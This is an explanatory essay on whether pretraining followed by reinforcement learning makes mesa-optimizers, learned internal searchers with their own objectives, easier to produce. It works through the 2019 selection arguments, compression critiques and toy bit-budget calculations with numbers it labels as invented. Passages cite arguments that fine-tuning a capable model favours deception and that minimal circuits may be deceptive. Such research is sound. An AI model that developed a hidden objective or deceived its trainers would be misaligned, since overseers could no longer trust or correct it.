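# Whether Pretrained World Models Make Mesa-Optimizers Easier to Produce with Later Reinforcement Learning

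## What a mesa-optimizer is, and what pretraining adds to the question

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches over possible outputs, plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective it represents. The term comes from AI safety research, where the concern is that training might produce such a model unintentionally, and that its objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on. The original arguments, from 2019, treated training as a single process that has to build all of a model's abilities. Developers now usually train a model in two stages, first to predict very large amounts of text or other data, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching goals. By the second stage, the model already contains a good deal of information about how the world works. This information may be most of what a model needs in order to search, in which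 case a little reinforcement learning could be enough to produce a mesa-optimizer. It may instead make search unnecessary, because a model with enough knowledge can often act well without comparing alternatives.

### The two optimizers

Programmers train a neural network by choosing a measure of success and running a learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numerical parameters in small steps to improve its score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this algorithm the base optimizer. It is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of the parameters. The trained network may not search for anything itself, but if it does, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" comes from the Greek for below).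 The standard it uses to pick is its mesa-objective. This is whatever standard happened to produce good scores during training, and no programmer specifies it.

Human appetite is a familiar example. Evolution, the base optimizer, favoured bodies and brains that led to more offspring. Those brains make their own plans, and a person choosing a restaurant compares taste and price, not the effect on how many offspring they will have. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a taste for sweet food, which helped our ancestors find scarce nutrition but now makes people overweight. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution this way, though they warn that the analogy will not hold up under close scrutiny.

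Their definition depends on what happens inside a system, so good results alone do not make it an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does no searching; a person did that earlier, when looking through possible designs. Hubinger and colleagues put ordinary image classifiers in the same category as the bottle cap. As an example of a system that does search, they cite TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search over predicted future states into the network. The case that matters for safety is a network that learned to search during training, though nobody designed it to. In every situation that came up in training, such a network could behave just like one that follows fixed rules, so it is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a network searches.

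### Pretraining, reward and world models

In pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Gradient descent then raises the probability of the word that came next in the text. This stage does not reward the model for accomplishing tasks.

Reinforcement learning works from consequences. The model acts, some procedure scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For chatbots the score often comes from a second model, which developers have trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Hanada sets out the simplest version of the mathematics. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let R(x, y) be the reward for that answer. To increase the expected reward, one moves the parameters in the direction given by the average,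 over answers that the model itself generates, of

R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x).

The second factor is the adjustment that makes answer y more probable, the same one that pretraining uses on human text. Here, though, the model learns from its own answers, each weighted by its reward. Reward cannot directly reinforce an answer that the model never produces, so the starting point matters a great deal. Developers also tend to keep the model close to that starting point. Proximal Policy Optimization, a common method, removes any gain from changing an answer's probability by more than a set proportion (20%, say) in one round of updates. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before reward training.

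Reward training that starts from a pretrained model ("later RL" for short) is part of what the industry calls post-training. Slides from a 2024 course that MIT OpenCourseWare publishes distinguish post-training from pretraining, which learns a model from data, and from search, which takes an existing model and a query and looks for the best answer. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that year's International AI Safety Report found that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

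Pretraining can produce a world model, which is internal structure that tracks the state of an environment and predicts how it changes, including after actions. For instance, a network trained to predict the next move in written records of chess games will do better if it keeps track of where the pieces stand. The term is imprecise. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) admits that he does not know what a world model is. He finds it unsatisfying to define one as anything that generates predicted observations, which he likens to defining a parliament as a thing that generates laws. The definition is true enough, but it omits the interesting question of how the parts arrive at a single output.

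Under any of these definitions, a world model by itself is not a mesa-optimizer. A weather model can predict that a storm will reach the coast on Thursday, but it does not rank a dry Thursday above a wet one or evaluate any actions. If it is connected to a program that tries out many routes for a ship and keeps the one with the least time in bad weather, the combined system does search. The program adds candidate actions, a score and a comparison, while the weather model stays the same.

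Evan Hubinger (2025) defends the corresponding claim about language models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He argues that training on prediction alone should produce a predictor rather than an agent, even in the limit, and he thinks recent scaling has borne this out. At the start of 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretrained models would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025, he had lowered this to 1–5%.

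The claim is open to question. Hanada holds that a mesa-optimizer can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including on next-word prediction. Hubinger and colleagues noted that because people plan, a network that predicts people may have to reproduce some of their planning. A network that predicts a grandmaster's next move might well search for strong moves, but it would use that search to make its prediction, and given a beginner's game it should predict the blunders too. Such a network differs from a model that chooses its own outputs by searching for what best serves a goal, though its search could make that kind of model easier to build.

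### Search and learned heuristics

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) tries to separate systems that search from those that merely act well, using a distinction from statistics. A direct optimizer works out each answer when it is needed. Given a chess position, it searches through possible moves and picks the best one it finds. An amortised optimizer has learned, from many solved cases, a function that maps a situation straight to a solution. Learning that function takes a lot of computation but each use takes little, so the initial computation is spread, or amortised, over many uses. The direct chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, whereas the amortised one needs to see millions of games.

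An amortised optimizer uses learned heuristics and does not compare alternatives when it runs. A direct optimizer does compare them, which counts as internal search if it happens within the network's own computation. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortised one converges on the best estimate of what solutions look like, given its training data. If the data contain no brilliant solutions, more computing power will not help the amortised optimizer find any.

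Real systems mix the two. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, uses learned estimates to suggest promising moves and judge positions, which narrows its search. People seem to do something similar, acting from habit in familiar tasks and planning when the task is new and they can spare the effort. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid as well, relying mostly on amortisation. So whether a given network searches may not have a yes-or-no answer.

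Millidge uses "mesa-optimization" to mean that a network trained to give amortised answers develops a direct optimizer inside it, because the best way to predict the solutions to some problems is to solve them. He doubted that current networks had much room for this, because a language model produces each word in one forward pass, a single run through a fixed number of layers, without the looping and branching that tree search normally uses. Critics replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that the space of such networks is very large. Millidge also noted that each word a model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a search could extend over many passes. This possibility deserves more weight now that models routinely write out long reasoning before they answer.

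*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) makes a different distinction. A selection process can generate any candidate in its search space, get an evaluation, and try again, and only the final choice counts. A control process gets one path through the world, and every step matters. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles are both controllers. A missile may use a simple world model to track its target but still compute its course from explicit formulae. Such a missile reaches its goal reliably, yet it falls outside the 2019 definition of an optimizer because it doesn't compare candidate courses. A chess program also controls the course of a game, but it does so by selecting among moves.

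Demski divides trained networks into mesa-searchers, which evaluate alternatives, and mesa-controllers, which steer towards an outcome using feedback and learned rules. His distinction depends on whether there are candidates to compare, while Millidge's depends on when the computation to find a good answer happens, so the two are not interchangeable. A mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense is a mesa-searcher in Demski's terms and a direct optimizer in Millidge's. Demski did not think mesa-controllers were safe just because they fall outside the 2019 definition. He thought that systems become agent-like before they reach explicit search, and that a powerful controller could be severely misaligned without ever having planned to deceive anyone.

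### Why the boundary is disputed

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged from the start that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition, and that this makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. They also left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a model to pursue a coherent objective.

This led to a dispute in 2020. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to train networks on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, with their parameters fixed, the networks still improved within each new game by trying the machines and then settling on the one that paid best. Some readers took this as one learning algorithm arising spontaneously inside another, and became more confident that mesa-optimization would be common.

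Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the experiment had shown nothing new. Any good strategy for the game has to keep track of past payouts, so basic theory already predicts the result. He also did not understand what people meant by the "likelihood" of mesa-optimization. If they meant the chance that a network's parameters encode a search algorithm, he thought the experiment was almost no evidence, because it recorded only behaviour, and simple bookkeeping would produce the same behaviour. If they meant the chance that a trained policy adapts to what it observes while running, he could not imagine an intelligent system that did not do this.

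Demski was among those who had become more confident, but he had made much the same point before Shah objected, using weather prediction as an example. A predictor can learn that rain comes in two-day spells, then that longer wet spells tend to continue, then that the patterns themselves drift over time. Eventually it adapts to so many regularities that it resembles a general-purpose learning algorithm, but it need not have acquired a goal at any step.

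The argument resumed with OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering. Some took them as a vindication of search, but Shah disagreed, saying it was always likely that systems would get better results by thinking longer. A mesa-optimizer in the strong sense has an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace, after which the same search would serve the new goal. This test is demanding, but someone could in principle carry it out on a network. Usage remains unsettled in 2026. For example, Ngo describes a student choosing between plans for becoming a chief executive as a case of selection, but a reader replied that it was control by Demski's criteria.

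The narrow definition is better for the question about pretraining. If every model that adapts intelligently counts as a mesa-optimizer, then capable models are mesa-optimizers by definition, regardless of which training stages they went through. The interesting question is whether pretraining makes it easier to produce a specific mechanism, the comparison of candidates against a represented objective.

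### Three questions in one

*Institutional AI* (2026) repeats an older argument that mesa-optimization is likely because gradient descent, when it trains complex models on diverse tasks, favors compact algorithms that do their own searching. The suggestion that starting from a pretrained model "lowers the bar" for mesa-optimization combines three claims, and some could easily be true while others are false.

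The first question is whether pretraining makes search easier to build. A model that already predicts the consequences of actions has a large component of a planner, so gradient descent might only have to add the rest. That could still be difficult, because gradient descent moves in small steps and the remaining parts may be of little use until they all work together.

The second question is whether less reward suffices, which depends partly on what reward does to a pretrained model. Hubinger thinks that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning just elicit a persona, a character the model could already imitate, and in late 2025 he thought this still largely described current practice. He expects that enough reward on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods would create coherent agents, and he had earlier put the chance of catastrophe by that route at 20–25%. If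 he is right, a small amount of reinforcement learning could change a model's behaviour dramatically without creating any search process inside it.

The third question is whether search still outperforms the alternatives. Pretraining supplies a huge stock of learned heuristics as well as a world model, and many of those heuristics come from the written record of people pursuing goals. If they already earn most of the available reward, there is little pressure for gradient descent to build a search, however easy that has become.

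## The selection argument for search, without and with a pretrained world model

The 2019 argument for expecting search starts from a limit on how much training can shape a network. If the network must handle a very large number of different situations, training may get further by building one general search procedure than by preparing a response to each situation. Hubinger and colleagues expressed this as a simple formula for training from scratch. Starting from a pretrained model changes the quantities in the formula, because a searcher then takes less additional training to build but also has less left to do.

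### The toy model of 2019

The formula measures optimization power in bits. Each bit halves the space of options, so narrowing 1,024 possible policies down to one takes ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits. With fewer, some of the remaining policies still perform badly, and the network may have ended up with one of them.

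These bits can come from training, when gradient descent selects highly tuned parameters, or from the network itself, when it searches for actions. For tic-tac-toe, training can supply all of them, because a few simple rules give perfect play. For chess and Go, the best programs in 2019 combined a trained network with a tree search that ran during the game. Hubinger and colleagues think search is attractive in these games because positions vary so much and each one leads to so many others.

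Suppose training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and the environment consists of N instances that each require a completely different policy. If all of P goes into tuning, each instance gets P/N bits. Training could instead build a searcher that supplies x bits every time it runs. Building it costs f(x) bits, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning. The searcher only ever works on the instance in front of it, so every instance gets the full x bits. The total for each instance is then

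(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the assumption is that training arrives at the value of x that makes this total largest.

The argument depends on tuning being divided among the N instances, while each instance gets the full benefit of search. Extending the searcher by one bit gives every instance one more bit, while each loses only 1/N of the bits needed to build the extension. The extension is therefore worth making whenever it takes fewer than N bits to build, so the best x satisfies f′(x) = N. With ten instances, training should extend the searcher until the next bit of search would take more than ten bits to build. With a million instances, that threshold rises to a million bits.

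Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which has to spread its selection over all the situations an organism might meet. Plants rely on responses that evolution tuned directly, and those responses have to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from their current situation, which is how people find good policies in environments none of their ancestors encountered.

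Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured a trade-off of this kind in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns through self-play with the help of a programmed tree search. On a 9-by-9 board, he varied the size of the search during play from 1 position to 512. With ten times as much computation in training, a network could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. Jones had not expected the two to substitute for each other so easily. His explanation was that a search during play has to optimize only one position, while training has to optimize over all of them, which is the asymmetry in the formula. But the trade runs in both directions, and in this game, more training steadily reduced the need for search. Jones also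 programmed the search himself, so his experiment has no counterpart to f(x), the difficulty of learning to search.

In the 2019 formula, N depends on how finely one divides up an environment, training cannot use more than P, and the computing power available at run time limits x. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that f(x) is roughly independent of N, reasoning that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. This assumption is doubtful for a network trained from scratch. To search, the network has to predict what its actions will do, and knowing how chess positions change doesn't help it predict what happens in a kitchen. The more varied the environment, the more it has to learn before it can search. A pretrained model has already learned much of this, so the assumption suits later RL better than it suits the kind of training Hubinger and colleagues had in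 mind.

### Compression and its critics

Search can also be a compact way to encode good behaviour. If a network must output a route through a long, complicated maze, a list of every turn is long, while a procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it may produce the general procedure even when only one maze appears in training. The saving is greatest where the details vary widely but the high-level features stay the same, as in Go. A network classifying random noise gains nothing, because noise has no features to exploit.

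The main reply came from Ivan Vendrov in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He points out that a computation with a short description need not be efficient. The usual measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, regardless of how long that program runs. Human programmers like short programs, which often use search, because their own time is scarce. Gradient descent works under different limits. In Vendrov's example, it adjusts a massively parallel computation with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Computation used to compare candidates is not available for running a better policy directly, and he doubts that gradient descent is biased strongly enough toward short descriptions to make up for this. He thinks the result might well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

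He makes an exception for domains such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. He also considers evolution a poor guide, because it is forced to compress by selecting genomes that specify a brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues had noted the same difference in 2019.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that Vendrov's picture of search, listing possible actions and evaluating each one, describes only the crudest method. Better methods, he argued, use tricks that work on a wide range of problems, and people who solve hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov answered that such people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, which he would not call very search-like. The disagreement is partly about what the word "search"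 means, but it also matters for how much computation search needs. Considering thirty well-chosen candidates takes far less computation than considering a million, but choosing them well takes knowledge.

Experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind language models, partly test these arguments. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained such networks on mixtures of simple tasks. In one experiment, the network sees balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and has to predict the next ball. It can memorize the urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the proportions from only the balls drawn so far, which also works for an urn it has never seen. Networks trained on few urns memorized them, and networks trained on many used the general method. Networks trained on a number in between learned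 the general method first and later switched to memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity:

log odds of memorizing = γn^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

Here n is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorizing predicts the training data, and ΔC is the extra complexity penalty for memorizing. They estimated complexity by running ordinary file compressors on the code and data for each method. They then fitted α, γ and a third constant, which sets how heavily complexity counts. With only these three constants, the formula closely reproduced the networks' predictions throughout training.

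This partly supports the compression argument. The networks learned the simpler method, even where memorizing would have predicted the training data better. But the complexity penalty stays fixed while memorizing's advantage in fit grows, so with enough training the networks switch to memorizing. Wider networks also behaved as if the complexity penalty were smaller, and memorized more. If that pattern continues, simplicity may not constrain today's very large networks much. Training on more tasks favors the simpler method, because the time until the switch to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks.

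Researchers disagree about why diversity has this effect. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), networks trained on a large but finite number of regression problems could solve new ones, even though the best predictor for their training data would have relied on the training problems alone. One interpretation is that the networks lacked the capacity to memorize so many problems. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* (2024), Nguyen and Reddy found instead that the parts of the network that memorize and the parts that generalize are largely independent, and that the outcome depends on how fast each learns. It is also unclear whether diversity prevents memorization or only delays it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*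 (2026) hypothesizes that a network never memorizes above a critical diversity, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorization even with many tasks. The basic effect still seems robust. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on test data rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100.

These experiments support the claim that diverse training favours general procedures, but none of the general methods in them has to be a search. For example, a formula can estimate the contents of an urn from a running count without comparing candidates. Whether a general procedure has to search depends on the task, particularly on whether a direct calculation would work as well.

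### Human modelling, time limits and programmed search

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if a network has to reproduce some of people's planning to predict them, it could probably reuse the same machinery for its own optimization. They add that this may apply even to tasks not explicitly about people, because a model of people is a useful starting point for predicting anything people produced. In 2019 this was a speculative point about some reinforcement learning tasks. It now applies to practically every language model, since pretraining consists largely of predicting what people wrote. In terms of the formula, pretraining lowers f(x) before any reward arrives, though not to zero, because training still has to redirect machinery that predicts other people's choices so that it makes the model's own. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that keeping tasks narrow might make mesa-optimizers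 less likely, but pretraining on text about almost everything is a broad task.

A limit on running time selects against search. If a network has to be fast, training should work out heuristics in advance and leave the network as little as possible to compute when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer, though they called this speculative. The idea goes back to *Open question* (2018), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a process that does the task well only because doing so serves some other goal. He suspected that it could not, because such a process has to reason its way to the conclusion that it should do the task well, and a smaller circuit could start from that conclusion.

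Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that time limits offer less protection than this suggests. A single task could combine a huge number of separate learning problems, such as classifying images according to whatever training examples come with them. A circuit that stored a solution to every problem would grow with each one added, while a learning algorithm takes a constant amount of computation per problem. Beyond some number of problems, the smallest circuit will contain the learning algorithm, which searches over possible models. A critic replied in the comments that people use machine learning when they don't know enough to write down good heuristics, and that the heuristics would be faster if someone could find them. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where he thought it would be hard to beat a step-by-step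 method like gradient descent, even for a large finite set of such functions.

Neither side of this argument fits real networks very well. A forward pass uses the same amount of computation whether or not the network makes good use of all its layers. As Vendrov points out, gradient descent holds computation fixed rather than minimizing it. Written reasoning raises the limit on computation, but the network isn't rewarded for staying well below that limit.

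Developers can also program the search themselves. If a tree search outside the network compares moves, the network only has to suggest and evaluate them, so it has less to gain from learning its own search. The same applies to a language model whose developers sample 256 answers to each question and keep the one that a scoring program ranks highest. Picking one answer from 256 halves the options eight times, so the program adds eight bits of selection that training doesn't have to provide. The program reduces the pressure towards internal search only if it also runs during training, because gradient descent responds to the scores the model gets then.

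### The toy model with a pretrained start

The 2019 formula needs only small changes to describe later RL. The illustration below is not from the 2019 paper, and its numbers are invented.

Let training have P = 50,000 bits, and let a searcher cost

f(x) = K + 100x².

K is the fixed overhead of getting any search to work, including whatever the network needs to predict the consequences of actions. The second term grows by a larger amount with each additional bit of search. Neither term applies if training builds no searcher.

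As long as the budget allows, the best size for a searcher is x = N/200, and it adds N/400 − K/N bits per instance compared with tuning alone. This is positive when

N > 20√K.

If K is 10,000, training starts to favour search over heuristics at 2,000 distinct instances. If pretraining has already covered all but 100 of K, that threshold falls to 200. Training would then favour search instead of heuristics on tasks with between 200 and 2,000 instances.

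This is what people usually mean when they suggest that a pretrained world model makes mesa-optimization easier to produce. But it includes only the bits needed to build a searcher, and pretraining also improves a model's behaviour directly. Suppose that training has a budget of 50,000 bits, a task has 5,000 instances, and success takes 20 bits on each. From scratch, tuning alone gives 50,000/5,000 = 10 bits per instance, half of what the task requires. A 20-bit searcher takes 10,000 + 40,000 = 50,000 bits, exactly the whole budget, so training can succeed only by building a searcher.

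If the pretrained model's existing knowledge contributes 12 bits on every instance, a gap of 8 bits remains. Tuning can close it with 8 × 5,000 = 40,000 bits, which is within the budget, so search is no longer necessary. But with K at 100, an 8-bit searcher needs 100 + 6,400 = 6,500 bits, about a sixth as many, so search still takes fewer bits than tuning even if pretraining doesn't reduce K. With only 100 instances, however, tuning needs 800 bits, the fewest of any solution.

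| Starting point | Gap per instance | Instances | K | Cost of tuning alone | Lowest cost with some search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 20 bits | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 (over budget) | 50,000 |
| Pretrained, K unchanged | 8 bits | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 16,400 |
| Pretrained, K reduced | 8 bits | 5,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 6,500 |
| Pretrained, K reduced | 8 bits | 100 | 100 | 800 | 875 |

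The budget for later RL is probably small compared with what pretraining puts into a model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-style networks trained from scratch can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 3.6 billion bits for a network with a billion parameters. It also cites an estimate by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that reinforcement learning provides only a few bits per episode (one attempt at a task). Bits of information differ somewhat from bits of optimization power, but a reward signal can't narrow down the options much further than its information allows. At two bits per episode, the 50,000-bit budget in the illustration would take 25,000 episodes.

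The number of bits needed to build a searcher matters more when training has fewer bits available. With 8,000 bits, training could not build any searcher if K were 10,000, and tuning would add only 1.6 bits to each of the 5,000 instances. If K were 100, training could build the 8-bit searcher and have 1,500 bits left over. This is the best case for the view that a little reward is enough to produce a mesa-optimizer.

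Mark Xu argued earlier, in *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* (2021), that the optimization power a model can apply at run time grows during training, while the power of gradient descent stays roughly constant. When training starts from a capable model, this gap is already wide, so Xu expected the model to work out its new training objective faster than gradient descent could build that objective in. But he assumed that pretraining had already produced an optimizer. A commenter thought this was probably false for language models, because predicting text produces a bundle of heuristics that match the statistics of human writing. If so, a pretrained model supplies plenty of useful bits, but few come from search, and Xu's argument doesn't apply until later RL has built a searcher.

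### Testing the assumptions

The illustration assumes that pretraining cuts K by a factor of 100, which could be far too much. If predicting consequences accounts for 9,000 of the 10,000 bits, pretraining leaves 1,000 for proposing actions, comparing them and acting on the result, and the threshold falls to about 630 instances instead of 200. The world model also has to be good enough for a searcher to use. A network may predict the results of ordinary actions well and those of unusual actions badly, and a search that picks the highest predicted score will tend to find the unusual actions that the network overrates. K also doesn't measure reachability, which is whether gradient descent can get to the searcher through small steps that each improve the score.

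The 12 bits may not be spread evenly either. Suppose that pretraining supplies all 20 bits on the 3,000 instances that resemble its data and none on the other 2,000. The average is still 12 bits, and tuning alone still takes 40,000. But the gap on the unfamiliar instances is now 20 bits, and large searchers need many bits. The combination of search and tuning that needs the fewest bits now takes 30,100, with K at 100. That is still less than tuning alone, but no longer by a factor of six.

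The assumption that instances share nothing exaggerates the case for search more. What a model learns from one real task often helps with others. If the 5,000 instances fall into 50 families, and what the model learns about one member applies to the whole family, the effective N is 50. Closing the 8-bit gap by tuning then takes 400 bits, and a searcher isn't worth building even if K is 100.

Pretraining probably increases this kind of sharing. A model that already recognizes two software bugs as versions of the same mistake can learn one response to both, while a model without pretraining might have to learn it twice. So the knowledge that favors search by lowering K also works against it by lowering the effective N. In the illustration, the fall in K lowers the threshold for search by a factor of ten. If pretraining reduces the effective N by more than that, it makes search less attractive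 overall.

Some tasks will have a high effective N regardless. Most chess positions after the opening are new to the player, and moving a single pawn can change which move is best, so familiarity with similar positions is of limited help. The same may be true of tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. Training on such tasks is what most worries Hubinger in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Every action in them leads to new situations, possibly too many for training to cover one by one.

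The formula also assumes that search uses none of the model's capacity once training has built the searcher, which Vendrov disputes. To include his objection, suppose that each bit that search supplies takes up layers and memory that would otherwise have supplied d bits through heuristics. The threshold becomes 20√K/(1 − d). If d is one half, a task needs twice as many instances before search outperforms heuristics. If d is 1 or more, search never outperforms them, however diverse the task is and however easy the searcher was to build.

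The size of d depends on how many candidates the network has to consider. Getting x bits by checking candidates one at a time takes about 2^x of them, which is roughly a million for 20 bits but only 256 for 8. A pretrained model that starts 12 bits ahead has about 4,000 times fewer candidates to check. A single forward pass probably can't evaluate a million candidates, but it might be able to evaluate a few hundred, especially if it does many of them in parallel. Good heuristics make search more practical in this way, as they do in AlphaGo.

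### Compression after pretraining

In the maze example, a searcher has a very short description because it needs little information about mazes beyond the fact that walls block the way. In richer environments, most of a searcher's description would be its world model. A set of heuristics that ignores most of the world could easily be shorter, so a preference for short descriptions may well favour heuristics in a network trained from scratch.

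Pretraining supplies the world model regardless of what later RL does, so the relevant comparison is between what RL must add to produce search and what it must add to produce heuristics. Search requires an objective and a procedure for proposing and comparing actions. The objective may be short, since a model that already has a concept of profit or checkmate only needs to refer to it. For heuristics, RL must add whatever the pretrained model doesn't already do well.

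As another invented example, suppose a world model takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, a full set of heuristics for some job takes 600,000, and search with its objective adds 5,000 to the world model. From scratch, search takes 1,005,000 bits in total, so the heuristics are shorter. If pretraining supplies the world model and 90% of the heuristics, the missing heuristics take 60,000 bits and search takes only 5,000, so search is shorter. If pretraining supplies 99.5% of the heuristics, the missing ones take 3,000 bits, and heuristics are shorter again. Compression therefore favours search most when a model understands an environment well but has few good heuristics for it. A new board game whose rules appear in the prompt might be an example, because the model can work out what each move does but was not trained on any games of it. Answering a routine email is the opposite case, since pretraining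 has covered it thoroughly.

This argument assumes that gradient descent favours short additions, which may not be true. Later RL usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the penalty depends on how much the probabilities of the model's answers change, which has little to do with description length. A compact search procedure that changed most of the model's answers could therefore incur a much larger penalty than a long list of slight corrections to existing habits.

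## The parts that turn a predictor into a planner

Pretraining can make search easier to build only if the pretrained network already has some of the parts of a searcher. Besides a world model, a searcher needs an objective, a source of candidate actions, a way to predict the results of each action, a way to evaluate those results, and a choice that controls what the model does. Training on text prediction strongly favors developing some of these parts but favors others much less. Later RL would have to add the missing parts and connect them all through small changes that each increase reward.

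### What prediction supplies

Candidate actions are the easiest part to get. If a passage in a chess book breaks off just before the recommended move, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and sampling ten times gives mostly sensible moves. But the model is predicting what a chess author would recommend, so it gives almost no probability to a strong move that no author would think of. Internal search also needs several candidates inside the network at once, so producing different ones on separate runs is not enough.

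Pretraining also supplies part of the objective. Representing what a character in a novel wants helps a model predict what the character does next, so a model trained on millions of stories probably represents many goals. But prediction doesn't require the model to use any of them to evaluate its own outputs, and the relevant goal changes when the story turns to another character.

Pretraining can also teach a model some evaluation. Text contains many judgments, such as commentary that marks a chess move as a blunder, and a model that predicts these judgments has learned something about which moves are good. However, the commentary comes after the move, and a search algorithm has to evaluate moves before choosing one. Training a model to predict strong players' moves can encourage this earlier evaluation, because strong players avoid most blunders.

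Anyone can ask a language model "what if I did this?" by writing an action into the prompt and reading the continuation, but the answer may reflect what usually follows the action rather than what the action causes. In hospital records, for example, patients who receive a drastic treatment may die more often than other patients because doctors reserve it for the sickest. A planner that relied on this association would avoid the treatment even if it saves lives. Text also contains explanations and reports of controlled trials, so a language model can learn what actions cause, but training it on prediction alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

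A choice that controls behaviour is the hardest part to get from prediction, because a predictor should reproduce what the author wrote even if it leads to a bad outcome. A small exception occurs when a later word determines an earlier one. In the discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives the example of asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, what to call someone who studies the stars. To begin the answer with "An" instead of "A", the model has to work out "astronomer" first. Next-word prediction therefore rewards looking at least one word past the word being predicted.

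*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) argues more broadly that next-word training should in principle induce planning over the whole sequence, because predicting words one at a time is mathematically equivalent to modelling whole sequences. But when a model generates text, it continues from its own earlier words, which differ from the human writing it learned to predict. This mismatch can compromise the planning.

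### What a capable agent must know

A theorem from Google DeepMind gives the strongest reason to think the world model matters. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent observes the environment completely. A goal can contain up to n subgoals in sequence, and the agent's chance of achieving any such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

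Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to some other state. By observing only which actions the agent chooses when given different goals, one can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof has the agent choose between pairs of goals. Suppose a robot will try to open a stiff door 100 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal. If its choice switches when k is raised to about 30, its policy must encode the fact that the door opens on about 30% of tries.

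The bound is tighter for agents that succeed more often or can handle longer goals. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it guarantees an estimate within about 7.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance. For an event with a 1% chance, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability, so an agent can meet the standard while knowing little about rare outcomes. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can act optimally even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

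They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's transitions with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly observe. It also shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem required.

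The converse does not follow, because a world model does not search by itself. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, but something still has to supply the objective and work out the policy. They also state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent with excellent learned heuristics for every goal would satisfy the theorem without comparing any alternatives.

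So the theorem supports one step in the argument about later RL, that a general agent needs the kind of knowledge pretraining provides. Whether the resulting system is a mesa-optimizer depends on the other parts.

### Planning inside language models

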